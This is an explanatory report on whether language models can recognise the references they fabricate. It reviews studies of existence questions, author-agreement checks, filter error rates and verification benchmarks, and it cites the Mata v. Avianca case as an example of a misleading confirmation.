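# Whether language models know when a reference they generated is fabricated

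## Fabricated references, self-checks and three senses of "knowing"

Large language models generate text by predicting, one fragment at a time, what is likely to come next. People routinely ask chatbots that run on these models, such as ChatGPT and Claude, for sources, and some of the papers and books the chatbots list do not exist. Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, gives a typical case. He asked GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, for recent academic papers on RFM analysis, a way of ranking customers by how recently, how often and how much they buy. It listed "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making", with four authors starting with Chitturi, a 2010 date, a marketing journal, and volume, issue and page numbers. No such paper exists, but the journal is real, the opening words of the title come from a genuine article, and at least two of the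 surnames belong to real researchers. Niimi attributes the false reference to the model merging several true records.

The form of that reference doesn't show that it is fabricated, so a reader has to search for the paper to be sure. Using GPT-4.1, the model that wrote the reference, to check it might be quicker. The reader could ask the model in a fresh conversation whether the paper exists, or ask several times who wrote the paper and compare the answers. Someone with access to the model's internal computations could also look there for signs that it made the reference up. Whether these self-checks work depends on what counts as a fabricated reference, and how to interpret a good result depends on what counts as knowing.

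### Writing references closed-book

A model works closed-book when it has only its weights, the numbers that training fixed, and no search engine or database. The weights contain no catalogue of papers. Training adjusts them to predict web pages, articles and reference lists, and the model can later reproduce a record word for word if it recurred often enough in that text. A rare record leaves only a partial trace, but the model still predicts each next word, so it fills the gaps with details such as a likely surname or page range.

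Niimi tested this account by requesting five papers on each of twenty computer-science topics, using each paper's citation count as a proxy for how often its record appears in the training text. Among the works that existed, the accuracy of the generated record rose with the logarithm of the citation count (a correlation of 0.75), and above roughly 1,200 citations the records were nearly verbatim. The test covered 100 references from one model, and citation count is an imperfect proxy, but the pattern fits the marketing example, where familiar pieces form an unfamiliar whole.

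Systems that search can be designed to avoid fabricated references. *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (Tay, 2025) describes one design that academic search tools can use, in which the system gives every retrieved passage an identifier, the model outputs only identifiers, and ordinary software replaces them with the full bibliographic records. The model therefore never writes a title itself. Self-checks matter most in the closed-book case, where there is nothing else to check against.

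### Invented works and real works with wrong details

A fabricated reference is a generated reference to a work that does not exist. Citing a real work with the wrong author, year or journal is a different error, and a common one. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked models from eight developers to supply the one reference removed from each of 69 biomedical passages. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper that the researchers could not find, 30.9% named a real paper with an identifier that led to it, 12.0% named a real paper without a working identifier, and 1.7% were refusals.

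References to real papers also contained many made-up details. When the identifier worked, the journal was right 97.1% of the time and the year 95.8%, but the author list only 51.7%. The wrong lists typically had the correct first author and made-up coauthors. This is a problem for any self-check that relies on author names, because a model may fail to list a paper's authors even if the paper appeared many times in its training data.

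Researchers also define fabrication differently. Niimi judged references mainly by title and found 15 wholly correct, 68 partly wrong and 17 wholly invented. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, scored each reference out of 100, with 60 points for the title, 20 for the authors and 20 for the year, and counted anything under 65 as hallucinated. A real title with the wrong authors and year scores 60 and so counts as hallucinated, whereas Topaz and colleagues would call it a real paper with incorrect details. Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, judged the title, authors, venue, year and DOI (a permanent identifier for publications) separately. Fabrication rates from these studies are therefore not directly comparable.

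### How researchers decide that a work does not exist

No search can prove that a paper was never written, so researchers look for the title, allow for small differences in wording, and treat a failure to find it as evidence that the model invented it. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (2023), Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues searched Bing for each generated title in quotation marks and labelled it hallucinated if nothing came back. Four computer scientists then labelled 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand. One agreed with Bing on every title, and the other three each agreed on 99. For a real title ending in "an insightful parody", the annotators agreed to accept a version that dropped the "an" but reject one that dropped the whole subtitle.

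Later studies mostly use bibliographic indexes, which are databases of publication records. Topaz and colleagues searched four of them, required 90% similarity between titles, and reviewed every candidate match by hand. Chen and colleagues began with one index, OpenAlex, and sent the doubtful cases to a second model with live web search, because OpenAlex may not have indexed a paper yet. Two experts agreed with the resulting labels in 93% of 200 cases.

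Searches can fail to find references that exist. Naser took 75 references that his three-database search had labelled hallucinated, had a model with web access search again, and found that 8 were real. Errors are more common when the references have to be extracted from published PDFs. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, extracted the reference lists of 17,842 papers from computational-linguistics conferences and flagged 2,950 papers in which at least one cited title matched nothing. Hand checks confirmed an invented reference in only 295 of them. Badalova and Mayr (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, ran five reference-checking tools on 71 hand-verified references, and the tools each wrongly flagged between 20 and 53 of them.

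Those last two results overstate the difficulty for experiments on self-checks, because much of the error came from software misreading PDFs, and an experimenter who generates the references already has them as clean text. Naser's 8 in 75 is probably a better guide to the errors that remain.

A non-existent paper can also be labelled as real. Sakai and colleagues found a Google Scholar entry for a 2024 conference paper that does not exist. According to Tay, when Google Scholar finds a reference that it cannot match to any document, it may create a stub record marked "[CITATION]", which then collects citations like any other entry. Tay also asked the free version of ChatGPT, with web search, about one non-existent paper. The output included the claim that the paper existed and pointed to a web page from a journal that had cited it.

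### Grounded in the training data, or existing

*The mystery of the phantom reference* (Harzing and Kroonenberg, 2017) traced an older case in which chatbots played no part. The publisher Elsevier had made up a paper by Van der Geer and others, "The art of writing a scientific article", to show authors how to format a reference. Conference templates reproduced it, authors forgot to delete it, and by October 2017 the Web of Science database listed 398 publications citing it.

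If a language model was trained on scientific papers, its training data probably includes that reference. A model that reproduces it is repeating its training text, but the work still does not exist. Agrawal and colleagues call text "grounded" if it has a basis in the training data, and they distinguish this from "correct". Their example is the claim that people use only 10% of their brains, which is grounded if the training text asserts it, but false. Conversely, a paper that appeared after the model's training ended exists but is not grounded, so the model could only produce its title by luck. They found such lucky hits to be quite rare.

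For most generated references, whether the work exists matches whether it appeared in the model's training data, so one web search can be used to check both. Agrawal and colleagues had no access to the training data of the models they tested and relied on this match. Tay doubts that old phantom references are frequent enough in training text to influence what models generate, though he knows of no study that has tested this. The distinction matters because a self-check draws on what the model learned in training. At best, it can show whether a work appeared in the training data, but it gives no independent evidence of whether the work exists.

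### Scoring a self-check

A self-check gives each reference a score, for instance the share of "yes" answers when someone asks the model ten times whether the work exists. The usual summary of these scores is the AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that a randomly chosen real reference scores higher than a randomly chosen fabricated one. Suppose three real references score 1.0, 0.9 and 0.4, and three fabricated ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1. The real references at 1.0 and 0.9 score higher than all three fabricated ones, and the one at 0.4 scores higher than two of them. The real reference therefore scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, which gives an AUC of 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and perfect separation gives 1.

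Mislabelled references limit how high this number can go. If 8 in every 75 "fabricated" references are in fact real, as in Naser's sample, even a perfect check will score those 8 as high as the other real ones, so it will rank them lower, as their labels require, only half the time. Its measured AUC would be about 0.95.

Someone who wants a usable reading list needs a cut-off as well as a ranking. The false discovery rate, the share of fabricated references among those a filter lets through, depends heavily on how many references were fabricated to begin with. For example, a filter might pass 80% of real references and 20% of fabricated ones. If 10 references in 100 are fabricated, it lets through 72 real and 2 fabricated, a false discovery rate of about 3%. If 55 in 100 are fabricated, close to the overall rate that Topaz and colleagues measured, the same filter lets through 36 real and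 11 fabricated, a rate of about 23%.

### Three things "the model knows" can mean

In the weakest sense, which we call separation, a model knows that a reference is fabricated if its responses separate real references from invented ones. A model meets this standard if its answers to questions about the references, such as a yes or no, a list of authors, or a stated confidence, give an AUC clearly above 0.5.

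A stronger claim is that the separating information is present while the model is writing the reference. Testing this usually means taking the model's hidden states during the writing, which are the lists of numbers it computes at each layer for each piece of text, and training a simple classifier called a probe to predict from them whether the reference will turn out to be invented. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) draws a related distinction for short factual questions. It measures a model's knowledge as the fraction of pairs, each with one correct and one plausible wrong answer, in which a scoring method ranks the correct answer higher. This is the same pair-counting as in the AUC, done question by question. The scoring method may use only the probabilities the model assigns to its output, or it may use hidden states, and measured knowledge can be higher with hidden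 states. But showing that the information was present during the writing requires hidden states from that moment, not a score computed from a finished answer.

The most demanding sense is use, in which the model can act on the information by withholding the reference or flagging it as doubtful. The test is whether its refusals and warnings fall on the references it would have fabricated. If a model has the information but still presents the invented reference as real, that is a report failure.

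Separation can hold when there is no evidence for presence or use. Agrawal and colleagues illustrate their method with the title "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey". When they asked the model directly whether the paper exists, it answered yes. When they asked in separate sessions who wrote it, one answer was Gelles, Moitra and Sahai, and another was Rao and Yehudayoff. The disagreement is a useful warning, and over many titles such disagreements can produce a good AUC. But it appears only when someone compares the sessions, so it does not show that anything was amiss inside the model when it wrote the title. The model also did not use the warning, since it still answered yes to the direct question.

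Naser trained a small classifier to separate fabricated references from real ones using only their text, without a database or any query to the model that wrote them. It reached an AUC of 0.876, and 0.834 on references from models it had not seen in training. Invented references evidently look a little different from real ones. A model judging its own finished reference could be using the same surface cues it might use to judge someone else's. A high AUC would then be weak evidence about what information the model had when it wrote the reference.

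Evidence of use is hard to interpret. In the study by Topaz and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, refused in 52.1% of its responses, stating that it could not supply reliable bibliographic information. Only 10.2% of all its responses were fabricated, the lowest share of the 26 models, but the share was 21.3% among responses that gave a reference. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which hardly ever refused, fabricated 13.0%. Comparing two different models proves little, but Opus 4.8 may have been cautious in general, without much sense of which references it was about to invent. Settling this would require rerunning Opus 4.8 on the same passages without letting it refuse, to see whether it fabricates mainly on those it had refused.

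## Asking a model whether a reference exists and who wrote it

Self-checks that use ordinary conversation are the easiest to run because they need no access to a model's internal computations. Agrawal and colleagues compared two of them in a study that first appeared in May 2023. For the existence question, the user asks the model directly whether a reference is real. For the author-agreement check, which the researchers proposed, the user asks several times, in separate sessions, who wrote the work and measures how much the answers agree.

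The May 2023 version covered three OpenAI models, and the version published in March 2024 added three from Meta. Developers have since replaced all six, so the numbers are a poor guide to how a current chatbot would do. They are more useful for showing how the results of each check changed as models improved, because the researchers ran the same procedures on models that ranged from weak to, for 2023, very strong.

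### Producing and labelling the titles

The researchers randomly selected 200 of the 543 specific topics in the ACM Computing Classification System, a subject index for computer science. They asked each model for the titles of five existing references on each topic, and repeated the request when a model did not return a list of five. This produced 1,000 titles per model. The researchers later questioned each model only about its own titles.

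They left out authors, years and journals because a title is less ambiguous than a list of names, which can vary in spelling and abbreviation. As a result, the experiment covers only invented works and does not test whether a model can spot made-up coauthors on a real paper.

The OpenAI models were GPT-3 (text-davinci-003), ChatGPT (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and GPT-4. The Meta models were Llama 2 Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. Based on Bing searches for the exact titles, GPT-4 fabricated the smallest share of its titles (46.8%) and Llama 2 13B the largest (76.7%). Many of the fabricated titles blended real ones. For example, GPT-4's "Privacy-Preserving Attribute-Based Access Control in Cloud Computing" may combine a real title about grid computing with the real title "Access Control in Cloud Computing".

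Every later number depends on the accuracy of Bing's labels. The researchers also tried academic databases such as Semantic Scholar, but these lacked many real titles, and Bing was more complete. The four computer scientists who checked Bing's labels agreed with nearly all of them, but they checked only titles from GPT-4.

The labels for ChatGPT's titles look less reliable than those for GPT-4's. Of 30 randomly chosen ChatGPT titles that Bing had labelled real, the researchers mark 26 as exact matches. Three of the others matched a longer title, and "Quantum entanglement for secure communication" matched a news headline about encryption. One of the exact matches, "Network Service Assurance", links to an IT company's page about its services. Some of ChatGPT's "real" titles are therefore probably fabricated, and a model that correctly identified them as fabricated would be marked wrong. All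 30 titles in the corresponding GPT-4 list are exact matches, so the gap between the two models in the results below may partly reflect more accurate labels for GPT-4's titles.

### Three wordings of the existence question

The plain wording asks whether the reference with a given title exists and tells the model to output only yes or no. The researchers expected problems with this wording because some chat models lean towards one answer to such questions. For instance, a model may presume that a reference is real if nothing indicates where it came from. The researchers therefore wrote two more versions that supply some context.

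In the dialogue wording, the prompt contains a short scripted conversation in which a user requests a famous reference, an assistant supplies the title, and the user asks whether that reference exists. In the list wording, the prompt states that a language model generated the references, shows all five titles from the original list, and asks about one of them by number, so the model can compare it with the other four. In the paper's example, the title "Principles of Artificial Intelligence: Planning", the model answered "no" to the dialogue wording and "yes" to the list wording.

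A single yes-or-no answer allows only two scores, so it ranks titles only crudely. The researchers therefore asked each question ten times and scored the title by the share of answers containing "yes". They set the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses each next word, to 1, so that the answers varied in proportion to the probabilities the model assigned to them. Blank and unusable answers count as "no", so a title with seven "yes" answers, two "no" answers and one blank scores 0.7. Repeating the question gave a rough estimate of the model's probability of answering "yes", which the ChatGPT interface did not return.

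The AUC depends only on how the scores rank the titles, so the researchers did not need the scores to be accurate probabilities. A score of 0.7 doesn't mean that the title has a 70% chance of being real.

The researchers asked each question in a new session. In a single conversation, the model would predict each answer from text that included its earlier answers, and the researchers expected this to make the answers agree far more.

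### Comparing three answers to the author question

For the author-agreement check, the prompt gives the title, asks who the authors were, and tells the model to list only their names. The researchers sent this prompt three times, again at temperature 1 and in separate sessions, and cut each answer off at 100 characters.

The same model then compares the answers in pairs. In a new prompt for each pair, it is asked to estimate how much the names in the two lists overlap, from 0 to 100%, ignoring small variations such as accents and middle initials. If either answer is not a list of names, the overlap counts as 0, so a model that says it could not find the reference correctly lowers the title's score.

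A title's score is the average overlap across the three pairs of answers. If two sessions produce identical lists and the third names entirely different people, the overlaps are 100%, 0% and 0%, and the title scores 0.33. For "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey", no two lists share a name, so the title scores 0.

The researchers first compared the author lists with ordinary text-matching software, but it was inaccurate on names and needed manual tuning, so they had the model compare them instead. This gives a weak model a second place to make mistakes. If the check fails on a small model, the model may be giving inconsistent authors even for real works, or it may be unable to tell reliably whether two lists match. The study does not separate these two causes.

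The idea comes from police interviews, where detectives are advised to question people separately and ask open-ended questions. Several witnesses who saw very little could all say yes to "Was the suspect holding a gun in their right hand?" If each has to describe what the suspect was holding, those who are guessing will probably describe different things. The researchers predicted the same for references. Repeated answers about a fabricated title would often agree that it exists but seldom agree on who wrote it, whereas if the work was in the training data, the model should keep giving the same names. The analogy is imperfect because separate sessions with one model are less independent than separate witnesses, and GPT-4 did sometimes name the same wrong authors every time.

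### How well the checks separated real and fabricated titles

Agrawal and colleagues plotted results for each wording, for the author-agreement check, and for two averages. One average combines the three existence wordings. The other gives equal weight to that average and to the author-agreement score. These are the AUCs:

| Model | Titles fabricated | Plain wording | Dialogue wording | List wording | Three wordings averaged | Author agreement | All combined |
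|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 46.8% | 0.885 | 0.842 | 0.859 | 0.915 | 0.877 | 0.927 |
| ChatGPT | 59.6% | 0.540 | 0.610 | 0.528 | 0.624 | 0.782 | 0.792 |
| GPT-3 | 73.6% | 0.555 | 0.588 | 0.534 | 0.621 | 0.695 | 0.710 |
| Llama 2 70B | 66.2% | 0.504 | 0.631 | 0.572 | 0.658 | 0.658 | 0.702 |
| Llama 2 13B | 76.7% | 0.500 | 0.686 | 0.546 | 0.696 | 0.657 | 0.723 |
| Llama 2 7B | 68.3% | 0.500 | 0.574 | 0.501 | 0.573 | 0.517 | 0.575 |

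The paper's text gives slightly different figures for GPT-4, 0.887 for the plain existence question and 0.878 for author agreement. With either set of figures, the two checks worked about equally well on GPT-4, since the margin of error on each is about 0.02.

The author-agreement check clearly beat the best existence wording on two models, scoring 0.782 against 0.610 on ChatGPT and 0.695 against 0.588 on GPT-3. The researchers also count Llama 2 70B as a win for author agreement, but there it scored 0.658 against 0.631 for the dialogue wording, with a margin of error of 0.04 on each. Averaging the three existence wordings eliminates that gap. On the two smaller Llama models, the dialogue wording did better than author agreement. The prediction drawn from police interviews therefore held for OpenAI's weaker models, but Meta's models gave it much less support.

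Results for the existence question changed most between models. ChatGPT's answers to the plain wording were barely better than guessing, while GPT-4's were the best single check in the study. Author agreement improved much less, from 0.782 to 0.877. The study gives only limited evidence that existence questions work better as models improve, because it shows one jump between two OpenAI models and no steady gain across the three Llama models on the plain wording.

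For the 7B and 13B Llama models, the plain wording scored exactly 0.500, and the researchers' calculation returned no margin of error. We would expect this if the model gave every title the same score, in which case its answers contain no information about which titles are real. But on the 13B model, the dialogue wording reached 0.686. The titles and the model were the same, so the difference of almost 0.19 comes from the wording of the question. Anyone who tried only the plain wording would have concluded that the model's answers carried no information.

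Averaging the checks gave the best result on every model, but the size of the gain varied. On GPT-4 the combined check scored 0.927, which means it ranked about 7% of pairs wrongly, down from 11.5% with the plain question alone. Most of that gain came from averaging three versions of the existence question, which raised the score from 0.885 to 0.915, and adding author agreement added only 0.012. On ChatGPT, author agreement alone scored nearly as high as the combined check, and including the thirty existence answers per title raised the score by 0.010.

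With Llama 2 7B, all the checks together reached 0.575, which is close to useless. The researchers had already noted in the 2023 version that smaller models performed extremely poorly. If knowing means only being able to separate real references from fabricated ones, which is its weakest sense, the study provides fairly strong evidence that GPT-4 knows and almost none that the smallest model does. Agrawal and colleagues write that a model can "in this sense" be said to "know" when it is hallucinating references, and they suggest that the problem may arise in how models generate text.

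### What individual titles scored

An AUC is an average over pairs of titles, so it doesn't show how individual titles scored. The researchers published the author-agreement scores of 120 randomly sampled titles, 60 from ChatGPT and 60 from GPT-4, half of each labelled fabricated.

Of the fabricated titles, 23 of ChatGPT's 30 and 26 of GPT-4's 30 scored zero, which means that no two sessions gave overlapping authors or that the model did not give lists of names. One fabricated title in each set had a perfect score of 1, and both closely resemble real titles. ChatGPT's was "Design and Implementation of Digital Libraries: Technological Challenges and Solutions", and the first half of that is the title of a real work.

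The real titles' scores are more spread out. Of GPT-4's 30, 19 scored 1 and two scored 0. Of ChatGPT's 30, 11 scored 1 and eight scored 0, including "Handbook of Imaging Materials" and "Statistical Inference: An Integrated Approach". ChatGPT had generated these titles itself but could not give consistent authors for them. The researchers suggest that a model may have a title in its weights without the authors. The label is wrong in some cases, but probably not in most.

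So in these samples, agreement is better evidence that a title is real than disagreement is that a title is fabricated. Of ChatGPT's 12 titles with a score of 1, 11 were labeled real, but so were eight of the 31 with a score of zero. A reader checking a ChatGPT reference should therefore trust three matching author lists more than three clashing ones, although how much more depends on how common fabrication is.

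### Using a check as a filter

A filter keeps the titles that score above a threshold and discards the rest. Its usefulness depends on the share of references it keeps and on its false discovery rate, the share of kept references that are fabricated. Agrawal and colleagues plotted these two quantities against each other for every check. Author agreement gave markedly lower false discovery rates than the other checks on ChatGPT and Llama 2 70B, but on GPT-4 the checks performed about equally.

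Suppose the filter from the earlier example, which passes 80% of real references and 20% of fabricated ones, is applied to 1,000 titles, of which 468 are fabricated, as in GPT-4's list. These percentages are invented but reasonable for an AUC of 0.88. If the scores of real and fabricated titles formed two bell curves of equal width, a threshold midway between them would give almost exactly this split.

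The filter keeps 426 of the 532 real titles and 94 of the 468 fabricated ones, which shortens the list to 520 titles and reduces the fabricated share from 46.8% to about 18%. Of the 480 discarded titles, 374 (78%) are fabricated and 106 are real. The filter saves a good deal of work for someone who would otherwise have searched for all 1,000 titles. The remaining list still needs checking, because nearly one title in five doesn't exist.

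A stricter threshold helps only up to a point. With author agreement, the strictest filter keeps only titles with a perfect score. In the GPT-4 sample, that would keep 19 of 30 real titles and 1 of 30 fabricated ones. At the same rates, the full list of 1,000 would shrink to about 337 real titles and 16 fabricated ones, a false discovery rate of 4% or 5%. This estimate is very rough because it depends on a single fabricated title. Whatever the true rate is, the user can't lower it by raising the threshold further, because all the remaining titles have the same score. To extend their curves beyond this point, the researchers discarded top-scoring titles at random, which shortens the list but doesn't change the expected proportion of fabricated titles.

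### When few references are fabricated

Now suppose that only 50 of the 1,000 titles are fabricated and that the filter works exactly as before. It keeps 760 of the 950 real titles and 10 of the 50 fabricated ones, so the surviving list has a false discovery rate of only 1.3%. But 190 of the 230 titles it discards are real, so 83% of its flags are false alarms.

The filter flags 80% of fabricated titles and 20% of real ones, so a flag multiplies the odds that a title is fabricated by four. Starting odds of 468 to 532 become about 3.5 to 1, and starting odds of 50 to 950 become 4 to 19. A flag is right more often than wrong only if the starting odds are better than 1 to 4, meaning more than 20% of the references are fabricated. If the filter flagged only 5% of real titles, a flag would multiply the odds by 16, and that threshold would drop to about 6%.

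Whether real use falls above or below 20% depends on the system, and systems with search seem to fall below it. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, checked the web addresses that ten such systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic cited. They counted an address as fabricated if it did not work and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of it. The fabrication rate ranged from 3% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search to 13% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in its deep-research mode, which writes long reports after many searches.

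With the illustrative filter, 11% of flags would be correct at a fabrication rate of 3%, and 37% at a rate of 13%. The comparison is loose because an invented web address can accompany a real paper, and Rao and colleagues did not test whether the models could recognise their own invented addresses. It still suggests how low the fabrication rate can be when a system searches.

In closed-book use, Topaz and colleagues found an overall fabrication rate of 55.4%, well above the break-even point, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of 13.0% is below it. If a user of one of the better models ran a check as accurate as GPT-4's was in 2023, most of the references it flagged would be real.

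This assumes that the check works equally well as fabrication becomes rarer, which may not be true. The references that a stronger model still fabricates could be the most convincing ones, and so harder to catch. But a stronger model may also recall authors more reliably, and in the 2023 study the model that fabricated least was also the best at checking. Only a new measurement on a current model could show which effect is larger.

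### The cost of asking, and the alternative of looking it up

The experiments with the OpenAI models used about 6.6 million tokens (the pieces of text that providers charge for) and cost $412 at May 2023 prices, including the Bing searches. The researchers ran the Llama models on their own machine with eight graphics processors.

The existence questions, author questions and comparisons for GPT-4 cost about $74 for 1,000 titles, or roughly 7 cents a title. The 3,000 Bing searches that supplied the labels cost $75, or 2.5 cents each. Checking a GPT-4 title by asking GPT-4 was therefore about three times as expensive as looking it up, and less accurate. ChatGPT cost only about $5 for its 1,000 titles, but its checks were much worse.

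Agrawal and colleagues call their methods "only partially reliable and impractically expensive" and point out that anyone who only wants to detect fabricated references would do better to consult a publication index. They studied self-checks to learn about fabrication in general, including kinds of claims for which no index exists.

The later work on web addresses supports the advice to look things up. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests whether an address works, and let them correct their citations before answering. The share of addresses that did not work fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool could not classify 10% to 20% of the addresses, often because a website blocked automated visits. The researchers opened a sample of these in a real browser, and most were accessible.

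A much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, did worse with the same tool. It called the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged as bad, and 7.5% of the addresses in its final answers still did not work. The model had these warnings in its input but failed to use them.

### Limits of the 2023 study

Some of the limits the researchers name are easy to fix in principle. All the topics came from computer science, whose papers and books are unusually easy to find online, but the researchers note that anyone could rerun the procedure on other topics. They also suggest asking about a work's year or venue in addition to its authors. That is difficult because the same paper often appears as a preprint, a workshop paper and a journal article in different years, so a model could give three different answers that are all correct.

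The researchers also had no access to the models' training data, and they gave every title one of two labels, although some titles fit neither. A generated title that shortens or lengthens a real one is hard to classify and can also distort the author-agreement check. For example, ChatGPT's title on digital libraries lengthens a real one and had a perfect score on that check.

The comparison between the two checks may not hold for other wordings of the questions. The researchers tried three versions of the existence question, and the best one differed from model to model, but they tried only one version of the author question. A better author question might have raised the author-agreement scores. On ChatGPT, where scores for the existence wordings differed by up to 0.08, a fourth wording might have overtaken author agreement.

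They also raise a possible bias in author names. Language models reflect gender and racial biases, so a model may be less likely to recognise some names as those of plausible authors. Name matching may also be less accurate for groups whose names vary less, because two different people are more likely to be mistaken for the same person. A fabricated title would then score too high if the model attributed it to people with such names. The researchers did not measure the size of this effect, and they recommend testing for it before building a product on these checks.

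## Why a plain "yes, it exists" is weak evidence

A reader checking one doubtful reference has only the model's answer, which is usually yes. How much that answer should change their mind depends on how often the model says yes to real references and how often it says yes to fabricated ones. Both rates depend on what the model learned about the literature, but also on how the question is phrased, how the title sounds and the conversation in which the reader asks.

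### How far a "yes" moves the odds

Suppose a model answers yes to 90% of real references and to 60% of fabricated ones. Given 100 of each, it approves 90 real references and 60 fabricated ones, so a yes raises the chance that a reference is real only from 50% to 60%. A no is stronger evidence here, because the model rejects 40 fabricated references and only 10 real ones, so a rejected reference is 80% likely to be fabricated.

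The chance that a reference is real after a yes also depends on how often references are fabricated. At the 55.4% fabrication rate that Topaz and colleagues measured for closed-book biomedical references, a yes from this model would raise that chance from about 45% to 55%. Scored on one yes-or-no answer per reference, the model would have an AUC of 0.65, because many pairs of one real and one fabricated reference get the same answer, and each of those pairs counts as half.

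Asking again helps only if the model's errors are random. If each answer were independent, with a 90% chance of a yes for a real reference and 60% for a fabricated one, ten yeses would be about 58 times as likely for the real reference. But if the model always gives the same answer about a given reference, ten yeses are no stronger evidence than one. The repeated questioning in the 2023 study by Agrawal and colleagues could average out random error but not a consistent bias.

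### The lean depends on the question

People usually worry that models are biased towards answering yes. One plausible cause is that chatbots are trained to be agreeable, and another is that people seldom ask whether something exists unless they have already seen it mentioned. Newer tests show that models can also be biased towards answering no.

In *HALLMARK*, Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) tested twelve large models from seven developers on 1,119 references, of which 513 were correct references to real machine-learning conference papers. The other 606 were faulty. Some cited invented works, but many gave the wrong venue or author list for a real one. The models labelled each reference separately, without search, as valid, hallucinated or uncertain. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 47.6% of the faulty references and 5.0% of the correct ones, while DeepSeek-V3.2 flagged 91.1% and 70.2%.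 Four small models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, with 4 to 32 billion weights, rejected at least 94% of the correct references.

The prompt probably encouraged this suspicion, because it casts the model as an expert in citation verification and defines fourteen ways a reference can be wrong. Asking a chatbot "Is this a real paper?" is a different situation, so the false-alarm rates from this test do not carry over to it.

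To measure the effect of wording, Kim and colleagues tested four models on 150 references with four versions of the prompt. Changing only the wording moved a model's false-alarm rate by 10 to 37 percentage points. The order of the models hardly changed (a rank correlation of 0.90), so the comparison between models is more reliable than any single rate.

The rates can change even when the wording stays the same. Between May and September 2026, the false-alarm rate of Claude Opus 4.7 rose from 7.2% to 15.4% and that of Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 12.7% to 16.1%. The researchers attribute such shifts to changes in the hosted services they used to access the models. A chatbot's reliability measured in spring could therefore be out of date by autumn.

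A reference's appearance may also affect a model's verdict. In *CiteAudit*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested the same models on two collections. The real references in one were official records from bibliographic repositories, while those in the other came from manuscripts and preprint platforms, where formatting is messier. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrongly flagged 94% of the real references in the clean collection and 26% in the messy one. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrongly flagged none of the 3,586 real references in the clean collection and 48% of the 2,889 in the messy one. Shi and colleagues describe the two sets of results as strongly consistent, which is hard to reconcile with the results for these two models.

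That comparison is not a clean closed-book test. The researchers report that the commercial models did not search reliably even when explicitly told to, but GPT-5.2's perfect record on 3,586 real references suggests that it looked up at least some of them. Still, a model's tendency to call references real or fabricated in one collection was a poor predictor of its tendency in another.

More reasoning does not obviously help. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing before it answers, flagged 62.3% of the real references in the test by Kim and colleagues. In a trial on 100 references, larger reasoning budgets did not improve results once the models had enough room to finish their answers. This makes sense if the difficulty is recall, since a model cannot work out by reasoning whether a particular paper appeared in 2022.

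### Titles that sound right

A title such as "A survey of X" is a difficult case for the existence question because most established topics have a survey. A model that had learned only this, and nothing about the particular paper, would answer yes and often be right. Its answer would reflect how likely such a paper is, and would give hardly any information about whether that one exists. This may be why GPT-4 answered yes to "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey" in the 2023 study.

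Fabricated titles resemble real ones closely enough that they can mislead even software that looks references up. In *Hallucination Detector*, Neralla, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 100 references that the detection company GPTZero had confirmed as hallucinated in papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference. Their tool found the closest real paper for each reference and scored how well the titles matched, from 0 to 100. The average score was 62.4 overall and above 93 for the 34 references that the tool passed or only partly doubted. Author names exposed the fabrications far more often than titles did, because usually none of the listed authors matched any author on the closest real paper.

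A closed-book model cannot check a reference against a database, but it may do something similar with what it remembers. When Kim and colleagues deleted the title from each entry, the share of real references that models wrongly flagged rose by as much as 35.5 points, so models evidently rely heavily on titles. The experiment cannot show whether they recognise a specific title or merely find it plausible, and only recognition would help them detect a convincing fabrication.

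The prompt in that study also invited judgements of plausibility. It told the model to consider, among other things, whether the title is plausible, the venue is real, the year makes sense and the DOI looks properly formatted. The invented paper on RFM analysis from the start of this report would do well on most of these points, because it had a real journal, a believable year and some real researchers among its authors.

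### Asking in the conversation that produced the reference

The best-known case of a misleading yes comes from *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal-injury suit against an airline in federal court in Manhattan. The lawyer Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT for legal research and wrote a brief citing decisions that no court had issued. Judge P. Kevin Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (June 2023) recounts that Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of them, *Varghese*, was a real case and whether the other cases it had provided were fake. ChatGPT answered that the cases were real and that he could find them in legal databases such as Westlaw and LexisNexis.

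ChatGPT had no access to those databases at the time, so its assurance could not have come from a search. Judge Castel fined Schwartz, LoDuca and their firm $5,000, partly because the lawyers kept defending the decisions after the court questioned whether they existed.

Schwartz's second question, about the "other cases" that ChatGPT had provided, shows that he was asking in the conversation that had produced them. A language model predicts its answer from all the text before it. In the same conversation, that text presents the reference as genuine and includes whatever the model wrote about its contents, so the answer that fits is that the reference is real. In a fresh session, the text contains only the title and the question.

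Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, measured a related effect with questions that didn't involve references. They gave ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions about whether a number is prime, whether a US senator with a given state and university had ever existed, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. The models nearly always gave the yes or no first and justified it afterwards. On average, ChatGPT was wrong on 60% of the questions and GPT-4 on 83%. The models justified these wrong answers with false claims, such as naming a factor that does not divide the number.

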